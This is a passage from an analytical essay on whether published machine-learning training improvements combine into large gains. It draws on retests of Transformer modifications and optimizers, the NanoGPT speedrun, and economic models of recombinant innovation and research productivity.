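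Retests of this kind can't rule out the idea that many tiny improvements could multiply into a large one. An unused idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.05 would lower the baseline's loss of 2.49 by only about 0.006, so a retest would almost certainly find no clear effect, whether or not the gain was real. The retests are therefore good evidence against large hidden gains in the methods they cover, at the sizes they tested, but almost no evidence for or against gains of 5%.

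Using the same random seed for both runs doesn't remove the noise either. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) removed part of the attention calculation and measured how this changed the benefit of one way of preparing data over another. The estimated change was −0.69. But building the altered model used random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 parameter blocks that the two models shared started with different values. When all the shared blocks started with identical values, the estimate was +0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

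### A small change in loss and a large one in ability

Sigmoid Attention ended training with a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average task score fell from 48.3% to 32.2%. Many tokens are easy to predict from nearby words, so a model can lose one ability almost completely while its average loss hardly changes.

Zhao and colleagues think the model lacks the ability to look up one particular earlier word. In ordinary attention the weights add up to 1, and a head can put nearly all of that on a single token. Sigmoid Attention instead gives each token its own weight between 0 and 1. Their version then divides that weight by the length of the text, so no token in a 1,024-token text can have a weight above about 0.001. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, fell from 42% to almost zero.

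That can't be the whole explanation. They report that the other 11 tasks lost 3 to 8 points each, but even with LAMBADA this accounts for at most about 11 of the 16 points. A score of 32% is also close to what random guessing would earn on these tasks, so the model seems to have failed at nearly everything. The division by length might be responsible. The texts used to measure the loss were all 1,024 tokens long, but many test questions are much shorter. This would make the output of attention far larger than it was in training. If so, much of the drop comes from this implementation and not from the published idea.

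A search that ranked methods by loss alone would have placed Sigmoid Attention near the baseline. The problem with AttnRes was easier to detect because its loss was 13% worse.

### Untuned baselines

Retests of optimizers show most clearly how a published gain can vanish. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the standard version of Adam. Earlier papers had mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, and several of them had used the same baseline recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only that recipe's learning rate could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, which could be enough to eliminate a claimed twofold speedup.

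"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" tuned each optimizer separately. It started from settings similar to those the optimizer's inventors used, varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. It tuned models of up to about 500 million parameters this way, then used the trend to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion. No optimizer reached the same loss more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. At that size, Muon's average score on the test tasks was 66.98%, no better than AdamW's 67.15%.

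Giving every optimizer the same settings would have been unfair. Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing optimizers before training ends can also mislead, because one that is ahead midway may fall behind as the learning rate drops.

Some of the original claims were more accurate than others. The optimizer SOAP was originally reported to give a speedup of 1.4 times over a separately tuned baseline, close to what Wen and colleagues measured in small models. Readers can check whether a paper's baseline was tuned, which gives them some basis for choosing which claims to test first.

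Careful retests can still disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared 11 optimizers. According to Wen and colleagues, it ranked two relatives of AdamW above Muon, while their own tests ranked Muon above both. They attribute most of the difference to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while theirs used at least 400,000. Both results may be right for the hardware each group had.

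The dispute about Muon matters more, because it is about whether a real speedup shrinks with scale. Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues think poorly chosen settings cause the decline. They worked out how the learning rate should change with the shape of each layer, and reduced the weight decay as the model got wider. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

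Qiu and colleagues have the better explanation, though they have not yet proved it at large scale. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for 1.2 billion parameters but confirmed them with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon may have run with worse ones. Speedups of 1.1 and 1.4 times differ by only about 1% in loss, a difference that slightly wrong settings could easily cause. Moonshot AI also used Muon in its trillion-parameter model, which suggests that the method remains useful at scale. A retest might have rejected Muon by the standard Narang and colleagues set in 2021, that a useful change should work without much tuning.

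Sometimes the literature contains too few comparisons to show which method is best. This happened with pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network to make it smaller. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers. More than a quarter did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and even the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. Later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones.

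Many papers confirmed that pruning can shrink a network a great deal with little loss of accuracy. Some of the methods were rediscoveries. A well-known 2015 paper, for example, reintroduced the method of removing the smallest parameters, which another researcher had described in 1989. Blalock and colleagues thus found a sound idea that had gone largely unused for decades, along with dozens of variants that nobody could rank.

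### What the retests can miss

Zhao and colleagues did not tune any method separately, because that would have made it unclear whether a gain came from the method or the tuning. But this means a method may fail only because the shared recipe suits the baseline better. LayerScale, which lost 0.91 points, starts each layer with almost no influence and lets it grow during training. Its inventors chose the other settings to suit this. Under the shared recipe, the layers may not have gained enough influence within 23 billion tokens.

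A fixed training recipe can also favour a new method. If the baseline's learning rate is poorly chosen, a modification that suits that rate will look better than it is. The retest may therefore have overstated some gains as well as missed others, and nobody can tell which results are wrong without tuning both the baseline and the modified model.

The retest also changed some of the methods and the conditions they were used in. Zhao and colleagues left out the part of HyperConnections that mixes the paths before each layer, because their code could not support it, and they applied Selective Attention's suppression within each layer instead of accumulating it across layers. The HyperConnections and AttnRes papers had reported gains in much larger mixture-of-experts models. SSMax is meant for long texts, but the retest used short ones of 1,024 tokens.

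The researchers chose the 19 methods to cover the main parts of a Transformer, and left out other architectures, optimizers and data methods. Because the sample isn't random, one can't multiply the share that succeeded, 2 of 19 or 6 of 19, by the thousands of papers in the literature. Methods well known enough to make the list may be better than average, so the share across the literature may be lower. But they are also the methods developers are most likely to have tried already.

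The clearest evidence that retests can miss a useful idea comes from Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*. He studied Canon layers, which add to each token's values a weighted mix of its own values and those of the three tokens before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, noise hid the gain from Canon layers. The gain became visible with 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Across models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, Canon layers, together with a reduced form of position encoding, raised the average score on 13 tests by 0.8 to 1.5 points. At every size, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers reached the same MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4 on that test.

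Allen-Zhu was testing his own method, and he varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. But he also tuned the baseline, which scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget. His code and results are public.

The runs at Tencent used less than a quarter of the number of tokens at which the Canon gain was still not visible, so that retest would probably have shown no clear effect from Canon layers. Primer, a Transformer design from several years earlier, already used the same underlying idea by mixing neighbouring tokens inside attention. Primer also introduced ReLU², which Zhao and colleagues tested, but they left out the mixing, which may be worth more. Finding the best places for the mixing took further work, however, so the original paper did not contain the whole gain.

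### How many runs a fair test needs

A fairer version of the Tencent study would test each of the 19 methods and the baseline at, for example, five learning rates, then repeat the best setting with two new seeds. That is seven runs for each of 20 configurations, or 140 in all. Zhao and colleagues made 26 runs at 1.2 billion parameters on their main hardware, which leaves 114 to do. Each run takes eight chips about 16 hours. At about $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price Allen-Zhu gives for his GPUs, the extra runs would cost roughly $36,000.

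Three runs per method can reliably detect only gains of about half a point or more. Detecting a gain of 0.3 points four times out of five takes about eight runs of each method, or 15 after correcting for 19 tests. Including tuning, the total is 240 runs without the correction or 380 with it.

Even this test covers each method in only one recipe and only on short texts. *OmniOpt* (2026), a newer benchmark of optimizers, also tests whether an advantage on short texts carries over to long texts and other architectures, and each added condition requires more runs. A laboratory that saved money by giving each idea one cheap run and dropping those that showed no gain would probably drop Canon layers, whose benefit appeared only in much longer runs. Those runs cost about $100,000 each for the largest model.

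## Whether improvements add up when combined

A retest shows whether a single improvement helps one recipe. A developer seeking a large gain has to combine many improvements in the same recipe, where their gains may not multiply. Suppose methods A and B each have a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2. If they work independently, their combined gain should be 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The interaction is the pair's actual gain minus this product, so it is negative if the actual gain is 1.25 and positive if it is 1.6.

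When two methods are combined, the gain is often smaller than the product of their separate gains because both fix the same fault. In ordinary attention, a head's weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, usually to the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink. Softpick, the best method in the Tencent retest, prevents attention sinks by letting all of a head's weights fall to zero. A gate that can turn down a head's output also reduces them, so Softpick probably helps less in a model that already has the gate.

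Some methods also can't be combined because they replace the same part of a model. A layer uses one activation function, so a developer has to choose between SwiGLU, GeGLU and ReLU², however good each is. Other methods need different settings. Muon works best at a much higher learning rate than AdamW, so a method tuned for AdamW's rate may stop helping after a switch to Muon.

Interactions can be positive too. Rescaling the vectors that attention compares (QK-Norm) makes training more stable, which may allow a higher learning rate.

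### Rainbow

In the 2017 paper *Rainbow*, Matteo Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind combined six published improvements to DQN, a DeepMind reinforcement learning program that had learned to play Atari games a few years earlier. Previous papers had improved DQN in many ways, but mostly one at a time. Tested on 57 games, the combined program learned faster and scored higher than programs with only some of the six improvements.

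Hessel and colleagues then removed the six methods one at a time. Performance fell most when they removed prioritized replay, which makes the program practise more on situations it predicted badly, or multi-step learning, which counts the rewards from several moves at once. Removing double Q-learning made little difference on the typical game, although it had clearly helped DQN when added on its own. Double Q-learning corrects a tendency to overestimate future rewards. Another of the six methods kept those estimates within a fixed range, and they suspected that this already limited the overestimation.

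Rainbow shows that published ideas can combine well even when some overlap. But experts picked its six ideas because each addressed a different weakness of DQN, so they were more likely to work well together than ideas from six papers chosen at random.

### Separate gains and combined gains

For language models, Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly. Multiplying the separate gains of the changes that lead from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gives 21.7, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the expected gain survived:

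ln 7.9 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.67

This figure overstates how well the small improvements combined. Both totals include the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer, which gave a gain of about a factor of six. Because that switch is a single step, none of its gain can be lost to interaction. The other four changes were to the activation function, the normalization, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33, which is less than a quarter of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale.

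The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how it is measured. The 1.33 figure comes from trends fitted to models of many sizes, whereas the separate gains appear to come from single training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared single runs of the old and new Transformers, the four changes together gave a 2.7-fold gain, or 78% of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale. The share of the expected gain that survived combination could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

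They also measured each gain by replacing a component of the modern Transformer with its older version, which could exaggerate the gain. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit.

Overlap has the opposite effect in such a test. Suppose A and B fix the same fault and either one gives a gain of 1.2. Removing only one of them from a recipe that has both makes no difference, because the other still fixes the fault. The separate gains would multiply to 1.0, less than the real gain of 1.2. Gundlach and colleagues found a product that was too large, which suggests that the parts of a modern Transformer depend on one another more than they duplicate one another.

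Most papers measure a gain by adding a method to a baseline, so a developer can't infer from the two-thirds figure how much of the gain claimed in those papers would remain when the methods are combined. The figure is still useful as a rough discount, since better measurements are scarce. The dependence between parts also makes old ideas harder to revive, because an idea may need components that current methods no longer include.

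### Pairs in the Tencent retest

Zhao and colleagues tested two pairs of methods at 1.2 billion parameters for which they had also tested both members alone. The gains are in percentage points on their 12 tasks:

| Pair | Sum of separate gains | Gain together |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm (0.53) and Selective Attention (0.45) | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| QK-Norm (0.53) and GeGLU (0.05) | 0.58 | 0.34 |

The first pair did worse than either method alone, but noise could explain some of this apparently strong overlap. An interaction estimate depends on four scores (neither method, each one alone, and both), and the noise in all four adds up. If every version varies as much between seeds as the baseline did, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The first pair's shortfall of 0.75 is about twice that, and the second pair's 0.24 is well within it. QK-Norm and Selective Attention were among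 the six best scorers of 19, so their separate gains are probably a little inflated by luck. At 3 billion parameters, QK-Norm with GeGLU scored higher than any other version, including QK-Norm alone.

Measuring an interaction between methods takes far more runs than measuring a single method's gain. Eight runs per method are enough to detect a gain of 0.3 points, but detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 16 runs of each of four versions, or 64 in all. Nineteen methods form 171 pairs, and testing all of them this carefully would take about 3,000 runs and cost roughly $1 million. Researchers therefore know much less about interactions than about single gains.

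### Six changes in IMU-1

*IMU-1* (George Grigorev, 2026) built a model from recent ideas without proposing any new technique, and a small group of those ideas combined well. Grigorev added four published changes to the architecture, a variant of Muon called NorMuon, and a form of weight decay that acts only when it pulls a parameter in the same direction as the optimizer's update. Together, the six lowered the training loss by 5.21% in a test model of 70 million parameters and by 4.5%, from 2.438 to 2.328, in the full model of 430 million parameters.

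If loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, the rule Qiu and colleagues used for optimizers, a 4.5% reduction in loss corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.5. That is a substantial gain from six published ideas. However, some of it may come from better tuning. Most of the improvement in the test model came from the optimizer, and Grigorev ran NorMuon at nearly 12 times AdamW's learning rate and describes no search for AdamW's best rate.

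His experiments are weak evidence that the ideas reinforce one another. Added separately to the test model, the four architectural changes lowered the loss by 0.020, 0.013, 0.012 and 0.002, or 0.047 in total. Added together, they lowered it by 0.053, and he suggests that they work better in combination. But the difference is only 0.006, and he reports no repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues saw their baseline's loss move by 0.015 when they changed only the make of chip.

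A second set of his experiments starts from a baseline whose loss is 0.050 higher, and he doesn't explain why. From that baseline, the same four changes together lowered the loss by 0.047. The difference between the two baselines is about as large as the combined effect of the four changes, so his results can't show whether the changes strengthened or weakened one another's effects.

The steps that make up the 5.21% can't show it either. Grigorev started with the four architectural changes in place, added NorMuon, and then added the new weight decay:

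0.047 + 0.094 + 0.031 = 0.172

He measured each step from where the previous one ended, so the gains would add up to the total fall in loss however strongly the methods interacted. To find an interaction between the optimizer and the architecture, he would also have had to try NorMuon on the old architecture.

Grigorev compares IMU-1 with SmolLM2, a model of similar size that trained on 56 times as much text. SmolLM2 averaged 0.586 on five tests and IMU-1 averaged 0.574. But the two models also trained on different data, and IMU-1's included carefully filtered educational text and worked examples of reasoning, so the 2.5-fold gain is a better guide to what the six ideas contributed.

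### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the longest public record of people combining training ideas. Contestants race to train a model with 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, using a machine with eight H100 GPUs. They may change almost anything, including the batch size, but not the data. They publish the code for each record-setting run, so the next contestant can build on it.

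The developer BlinkDL, in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, keeps a copy of the contest's page with the records up to November 2024:

| Date in 2024 | Minutes | Main change | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 45.0 | starting recipe | – |
| 6 June | 31.4 | newer architecture, tuned learning rate | 1.43 |
| 4 October | 24.9 | Muon | 1.26 |
| 11 October | 22.3 | improvements to Muon | 1.12 |
| 14 October | 15.2 | newer architecture, padded embeddings | 1.47 |
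| 18 October | 13.1 | Muon's calculations shared among the GPUs | 1.16 |
| 18 October | 12.0 | new version of PyTorch | 1.09 |
| 3 November | 10.8 | separate tables for reading and predicting tokens | 1.11 |
| 6 November | 8.2 | shortcuts between layers, small tweaks | 1.32 |
| 8 November | 7.8 | lower-precision arithmetic | 1.05 |
| 10 November | 7.2 | more shortcuts, doubled learning rate | 1.08 |

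Published ideas account for much of this 6.2-fold speedup. The newer architecture consisted of rotary position encoding, QK-Norm and ReLU², all published about three years earlier or more. A limit on extreme outputs came from Google's Gemma 2 model. The shortcuts of 6 November partly followed a paper published just the month before. The speedups from the five records that mainly changed the architecture multiply to about 3.3, although most of those records also included tuning, engineering or other small changes. The speedups from the two Muon records multiply to 1.4, and those from the three engineering records to 1.3.

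By 8 November the model needed 1.7 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 5.9-fold reduction, and training time had fallen 5.8-fold. The speedup therefore came mostly from using less training compute.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, a 2025 Meta study by Zhao, Magka and colleagues, counts 21 records up to May 2025, when the fastest run took less than three minutes. The 20 steps from the first record to the last made the run 15 times faster, an average factor of about 1.14 per step. The steps may have combined so well partly because they affected different parts of the recipe, including the optimizer, the attention, the embeddings and the low-level code.

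The record had fallen to about three minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by October, making the recipe about 19 times as fast as the original. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR Dropped by 20% in 3 Months*, a post by one of the record holders, describes 16 changes from this period, a few of which an AI system found. On average, each change made training about 1.6% faster.

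Published work contributed less to these later records. Contestants did use FlashAttention-3 and, from a May 2025 paper, Polar Express, which calculates Muon's updates more accurately. But the record holder, a hobbyist who doesn't work in AI, devised most of the changes. The post advises against searching papers for ideas to apply to a heavily tuned recipe, because everyone else has already tried them. It recommends studying what the model does with its data instead.

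One of these home-made changes adds a small fraction of the previous token's values to each token. The fraction learned in training was about 7%. Canon layers and Primer, described in the previous section, use much the same idea. The literature therefore still contained a useful idea for this recipe, though the record holder apparently found it another way.

### What the speedrun total measures

Every record was set with all the earlier changes in place, so the 15-fold and 19-fold totals are combined gains and don't need to be reduced to account for interactions between ideas. But they don't show how much each idea would have gained on its own. Contestants also kept only what helped the current recipe, so an idea that duplicated one already in use would not appear in the list of records. For instance, *modded nanogpt value embeddings* (snimu, 2025) reports an unofficial record in a version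 of the contest with a larger model, along with many experiments that did not work.

Some interactions affected how fast the computation ran rather than how well the model learned. The recipe includes a set of numbers that control how strongly the parts of the model connect. According to the record holder's post, training was noticeably slower with 56 or 72 of these numbers than with 64, possibly because of how GPUs read memory. A good method that needed eight more could have looked harmful because of this slowdown.

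The gains only partly carry over to larger models. Contestants scaled the version of 18 October 2024 up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for the older recipe, a 2.5-fold saving. At the contest's usual size, the recipe of that date was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the original. The two tests use different measures, but they suggest that about 70% of the gain, measured on a log scale, remained after a 12-fold increase in size. According to both the contest's page and the record holder's post, some tricks won't work at larger scales. Muon is the clearest success, since developers now use it in far larger models.

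The size of the combined gain also depends on the starting point. The 45-minute recipe was essentially GPT-2 with better data and faster code, so many of the early gains came from bringing it up to date. A leading laboratory already has most of those gains, so it is closer to where the contest was in mid-2025, when 16 further changes together gave about a 1.3-fold gain.

### A thousand papers

The size of the unused stock depends heavily on how improvements interact. Suppose 1,000 papers each claim a compute-equivalent gain of 1.05. If every claim were true and all the gains multiplied, the total would be 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.5 × 10²¹. The billion-parameter model from the first section, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train, would then need less than one operation. That is impossible, so most of the claims must be false, or overlap, or both.

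If n ideas work and fit into the same recipe, each has a gain of g, and interaction leaves a share k of the gain in logarithms, the total is:

G = g^(n·k)

The table shows the total with k = 1, where gains multiply fully, and with k = 2/3, the rough discount from Gundlach and colleagues.

| Assumption | Ideas used | k = 1 | k = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the claims are real | 100 | 131 | 26 |
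| 5% are real | 50 | 11.5 | 5.1 |
| 5% are real, but each gains only 1.02 | 50 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 5% are real, but they compete for 20 places | 20 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 5% are real, but they compete for 10 places | 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1% are real | 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

With 5% of the claims real and the two-thirds discount, the total gain is about fivefold, or a year and a half of progress at a threefold improvement per year. If the 50 working ideas are alternatives for only ten parts of the recipe, such as the optimizer or the activation function, the total falls to 1.4-fold, less than four months of progress. Halving either the number of usable ideas or the share that survives reduces the total to its square root, so an 11.5-fold gain becomes 3.4-fold.

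The discount is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' four Transformer changes imply two different shares, 0.23 and 0.78, which give total gains for the 50 ideas of a factor of 1.7 and a factor of 6.8. Even a factor of 1.7 would be valuable to a laboratory, but it is much too small for the sudden leap that so many unused ideas might seem to make possible.

A fixed discount probably overstates the combined gain from a long list of ideas, because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the list. Fifty ideas form 1,225 pairs, and 100 ideas form 4,950. Suppose each idea gives a 5% improvement on its own, but each pair loses 0.1% to overlap. Fifty ideas would then multiply performance by about 3.4 instead of 11.5. A fifty-first idea would add about 5% and lose about 5% to overlap with the other fifty, so it would no longer help. With 100 ideas, the overlaps would cancel the entire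 gain.

Real overlaps would vary, and a developer could leave out the ideas that conflict most. But an average overlap of 0.1% is far too small for any of the experiments in this section to detect, so a developer would have to test the whole combination to find out whether it works.

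## What studies of recombination and research productivity show

A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. With so many pairs, some are probably excellent even if nearly all are useless. In economists' models of technology in general, the gain depends less on the number of combinations than on how much better the best combinations are than the rest and how many combinations people can test.

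### The limit on processing ideas

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compares the production of ideas to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed better ones. Each good new variety can become a parent in later crosses, so the possible crosses soon outnumber what the breeders could plant. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

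A laboratory that can test 500 combinations a year will leave most of them untested whether it has 4,950 pairs to choose from or 499,500. The longer list helps only if the laboratory can tell which pairs deserve a test. If Weitzman is right, possible combinations are already abundant and the main limit is the capacity to evaluate them, so a language model would help more by reliably judging combinations than by reading papers and suggesting new ones.

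Inventors often combine existing technologies. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) cites research showing that half of American patents in the 1800s combined older technologies in a new way, and that over three-quarters have done so in recent decades. But people patent only the combinations they think are worth protecting, so patents are weak evidence of how good a typical combination is. Jones also repeats a remark that another economist, George Akerlof, supposedly made at a seminar about the huge number of possible combinations: "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!"

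### The best of many draws

Jones treats the quality of each combination as a random draw and assumes that people use only the best one they have found. He shows that, for almost any distribution of quality, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/K after K draws. A laboratory that had tested 4,950 pairs would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of setting a new record with its next test. If it went on to test all 499,500, it would break its record only four or five more times on average.

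The value of those records depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly combinations become rarer as quality rises. In an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the share of combinations with quality above x is e^(−θx), where θ sets how quickly the share falls. The best of K draws, Z, will usually be near the level that one draw in K exceeds:

K · e^(−θZ) = 1, so Z = ln K / θ

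The best draw therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. The logarithm of 4,950 is 8.51 and that of 499,500 is 13.12, so a hundredfold increase in the number of pairs raises the expected quality of the best by only about 54%. (The formula is an approximation, and the exact average rises by 51%.)

The result is very different if the tail is fat. In a Pareto distribution, which describes the sizes of cities, the share above x is x^(−β), and the best draw grows as a power of K:

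Z = K^(1/β)

With β = 2, the same increase in pairs makes the best one about ten times as good, and with β = 5, which gives a thinner tail, 2.5 times as good. The number of pairs is the same in all these cases, so we can't tell from the count alone whether a search would bring a large gain.

Jones's main result better supports the idea of a large jump. If a recipe may include any number of ingredients, N ingredients allow 2^N recipes. The logarithm of that number is proportional to N, so even with a thin tail the best recipe improves in proportion to N. Going from 100 ideas to 1,000 would then make the best recipe ten times as good, compared with 54% better when recipes are limited to pairs. This seems closer to AI training than the calculation for pairs, because a training recipe combines dozens of methods.

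But the result assumes that researchers have learned the quality of every recipe, and 1,000 ideas allow about 10³⁰¹ recipes. Jones replies that people can quickly discard bad combinations, such as chicken ice cream. He compares researchers to chess grandmasters, who often find the best move without examining most of the possible lines. The comparison is weaker for training methods, because grandmasters have learned from thousands of games with clear results, while researchers have seen few careful tests of combined methods.

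Jones also assumes that the draws are independent and leaves correlated draws to later work. Pairs of ideas aren't independent, since with 1,000 ideas each one belongs to 999 pairs. If an idea is good, many of its pairs will be good too, so the 499,500 pairs contain less variety than the same number of unrelated draws. If ideas never interacted, the best pair would be the two best ideas, and 1,000 tests of single ideas would be enough to find it. Testing pairs is worthwhile only to the extent that interactions change the ranking, and the few interactions measured between training methods are mostly negative or too small to separate from noise.

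### Thin and fat tails in practice

Jones thinks the patent record favours thin tails. If the tail is fat, each new record tends to be a large proportional improvement, so a constant number of new ideas per year can sustain steady growth. New records in a thin tail are only slightly better than the last, so steady growth requires more and more of them. American inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which looked like support for a fat tail. But the total, including foreign inventors, reached 390,000 in 2019. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents, based on their text, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but economic growth did not accelerate to match.

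Jones acknowledges that none of these measures is very good, and changes in patent law account for some of the increase. Patents also cover fields as different as leather and computers, so the tail of their distribution could differ from that of training methods.

For training methods, the answer also depends on how one measures quality. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so their logarithms are a natural measure. Jones notes that if the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential distribution, the quantity itself has a Pareto distribution. The same ideas can therefore have a thin-tailed distribution of logarithmic gains and a fat-tailed distribution of compute savings.

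A fat tail in this sense doesn't guarantee large gains. If the logarithm of a pair's gain follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.05 (a saving of about 5%), the gains themselves follow a Pareto distribution with β = 20. The best of 4,950 pairs would then have a gain of about 1.53, and the best of 499,500 about 1.93. Either would be useful to a laboratory, but a hundred times as many pairs would improve the best result by only 26%.

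That distribution can't be right for all training ideas. Ho and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, and the distribution would produce a gain that large only about once in 10¹⁷ draws. Such gains are rare, but they must be much more common than that. A few large changes probably brought most of the progress in language models, which suggests that the true distribution has a fatter tail. A wide search would then be more valuable, but nearly all its value would come from a handful of finds, and a search that missed them would achieve little. Nobody has measured the tail for untested combinations of published methods.

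### Ranking combinations before testing them

A better ranking may be worth more than a longer list. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, describe an innovator who uses a predictive model to estimate each combination's chance of success, sorts the combinations by that estimate and tests them from the top. The innovator stops at the first success, or when the chance of success no longer justifies the cost of another test. If the chances are q₁, q₂ and so on, the probability of at least one success in n tests is:

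1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

Suppose 1 pair in 1,000 works, a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $10,000. Testing pairs at random would lose money, because the average return on a test is $1,000. If a predictive model could pick out a group in which 1 pair in 20 works, the average return would rise to $50,000. A hundred tests from that group would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success, compared with about 10% for a hundred random tests, and the search would usually end much sooner.

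In this basic version, Agrawal and colleagues assume that a combination that passes its test really works, but tests of training methods are too noisy for that assumption to hold. If 5% of useless pairs pass by luck, 1,000 random tests would yield about one real success and 50 false ones, while 1,000 tests in the better group would yield about 50 real successes and 48 false ones. A good ranking therefore saves tests and also makes a positive result much more credible.

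They consider Jones's model ingenious but object that it depends on evaluating every possibility. In their own model, better predictions can raise or lower the number of tests worth running, because they make some combinations look more promising and rule out others. They also warn that AI's benefits may not appear unless innovators invest in more testing capacity. Weitzman's limit would still apply, though each test would achieve more.

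Their model is about fixed sets of designs, such as molecules or protein sequences. They suggest that a general model of combining ideas might suit AI that approaches human-like intelligence, but that the uses of AI they saw in 2023 were narrower. The difference matters because a predictive model needs results to learn from. A drug company can train one on measurements of many molecules, all described in the same way. Training methods have no comparable set of results, and even the Tencent retest allows an estimate of the interaction for only two pairs. A language model may be able to rank ideas based on published papers, but those papers contain few direct comparisons of combinations.

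### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that researchers have become less productive over time, which suggests that having more ideas to combine is not enough to speed up progress. They measured research productivity by dividing the rate of improvement in a technology by the number of researchers working on it. For example, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

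The main objection is that the measure treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. After 20 doublings, the next one adds about a million times as many transistors as the first did. If output were measured in transistors added, each researcher would have become about 58,000 times as productive over the same period. Critics argue that many technologies improve by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, in which case the measure would fall even if researchers were as inventive as ever.

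Percentages seem the better measure of training efficiency. A method with a 1.2-fold efficiency gain saves a sixth of the compute whether the existing recipe is good or bad, and a developer with a fixed budget cares about that share. The objection is therefore weaker here than for, say, crop yields, where a farmer may care about the extra tonnes.

Even if the decline is real, its cause is uncertain. Researchers may have used up the easier ideas, so that the remaining ones take more work to find. In that case, the literature would contain few easy improvements. Or papers may have multiplied faster than anyone can read and test them, as Weitzman's argument would suggest, so that useful combinations have gone unnoticed. AI would help much more in the second case. We can't tell which explanation is right from productivity figures, because they count researchers and results but don't include which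 ideas the researchers tried. The figures do make it hard to argue that a growing supply of ideas speeds up progress by itself.

### Unusual combinations and citations

Other researchers have looked for the kinds of combination that succeed, using the reference lists of millions of papers. Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers. For every two journals that a paper cites, they compared how often papers cite the two together with how often this would happen if the references were shuffled at random:

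z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Uzzi and colleagues compared how often papers cited two journals together with how often they would if the citations were shuffled. If papers cite two journals together 30 times, and shuffling gives an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, then z is −4 and the pairing is unusual. They used the median z of a paper's pairings to measure how conventional it was overall, and the lowest tenth to measure how unusual its strangest pairings were. Papers that were very conventional overall but included some unusual pairings were about twice as likely as others to become highly cited.

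A search for training methods could imitate this pattern by keeping a standard recipe and adding one or two ideas from elsewhere. Muon fits the pattern fairly well, since it changed one step of a standard recipe using a procedure from numerical mathematics. But the finding is a correlation. Good researchers may read more widely and also write better papers, and a paper can attract citations because its topic is popular.

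More recent studies have tried to separate popularity from the replacement of older work with a "disruption index". For a given paper, let Nᵢ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. The index is:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

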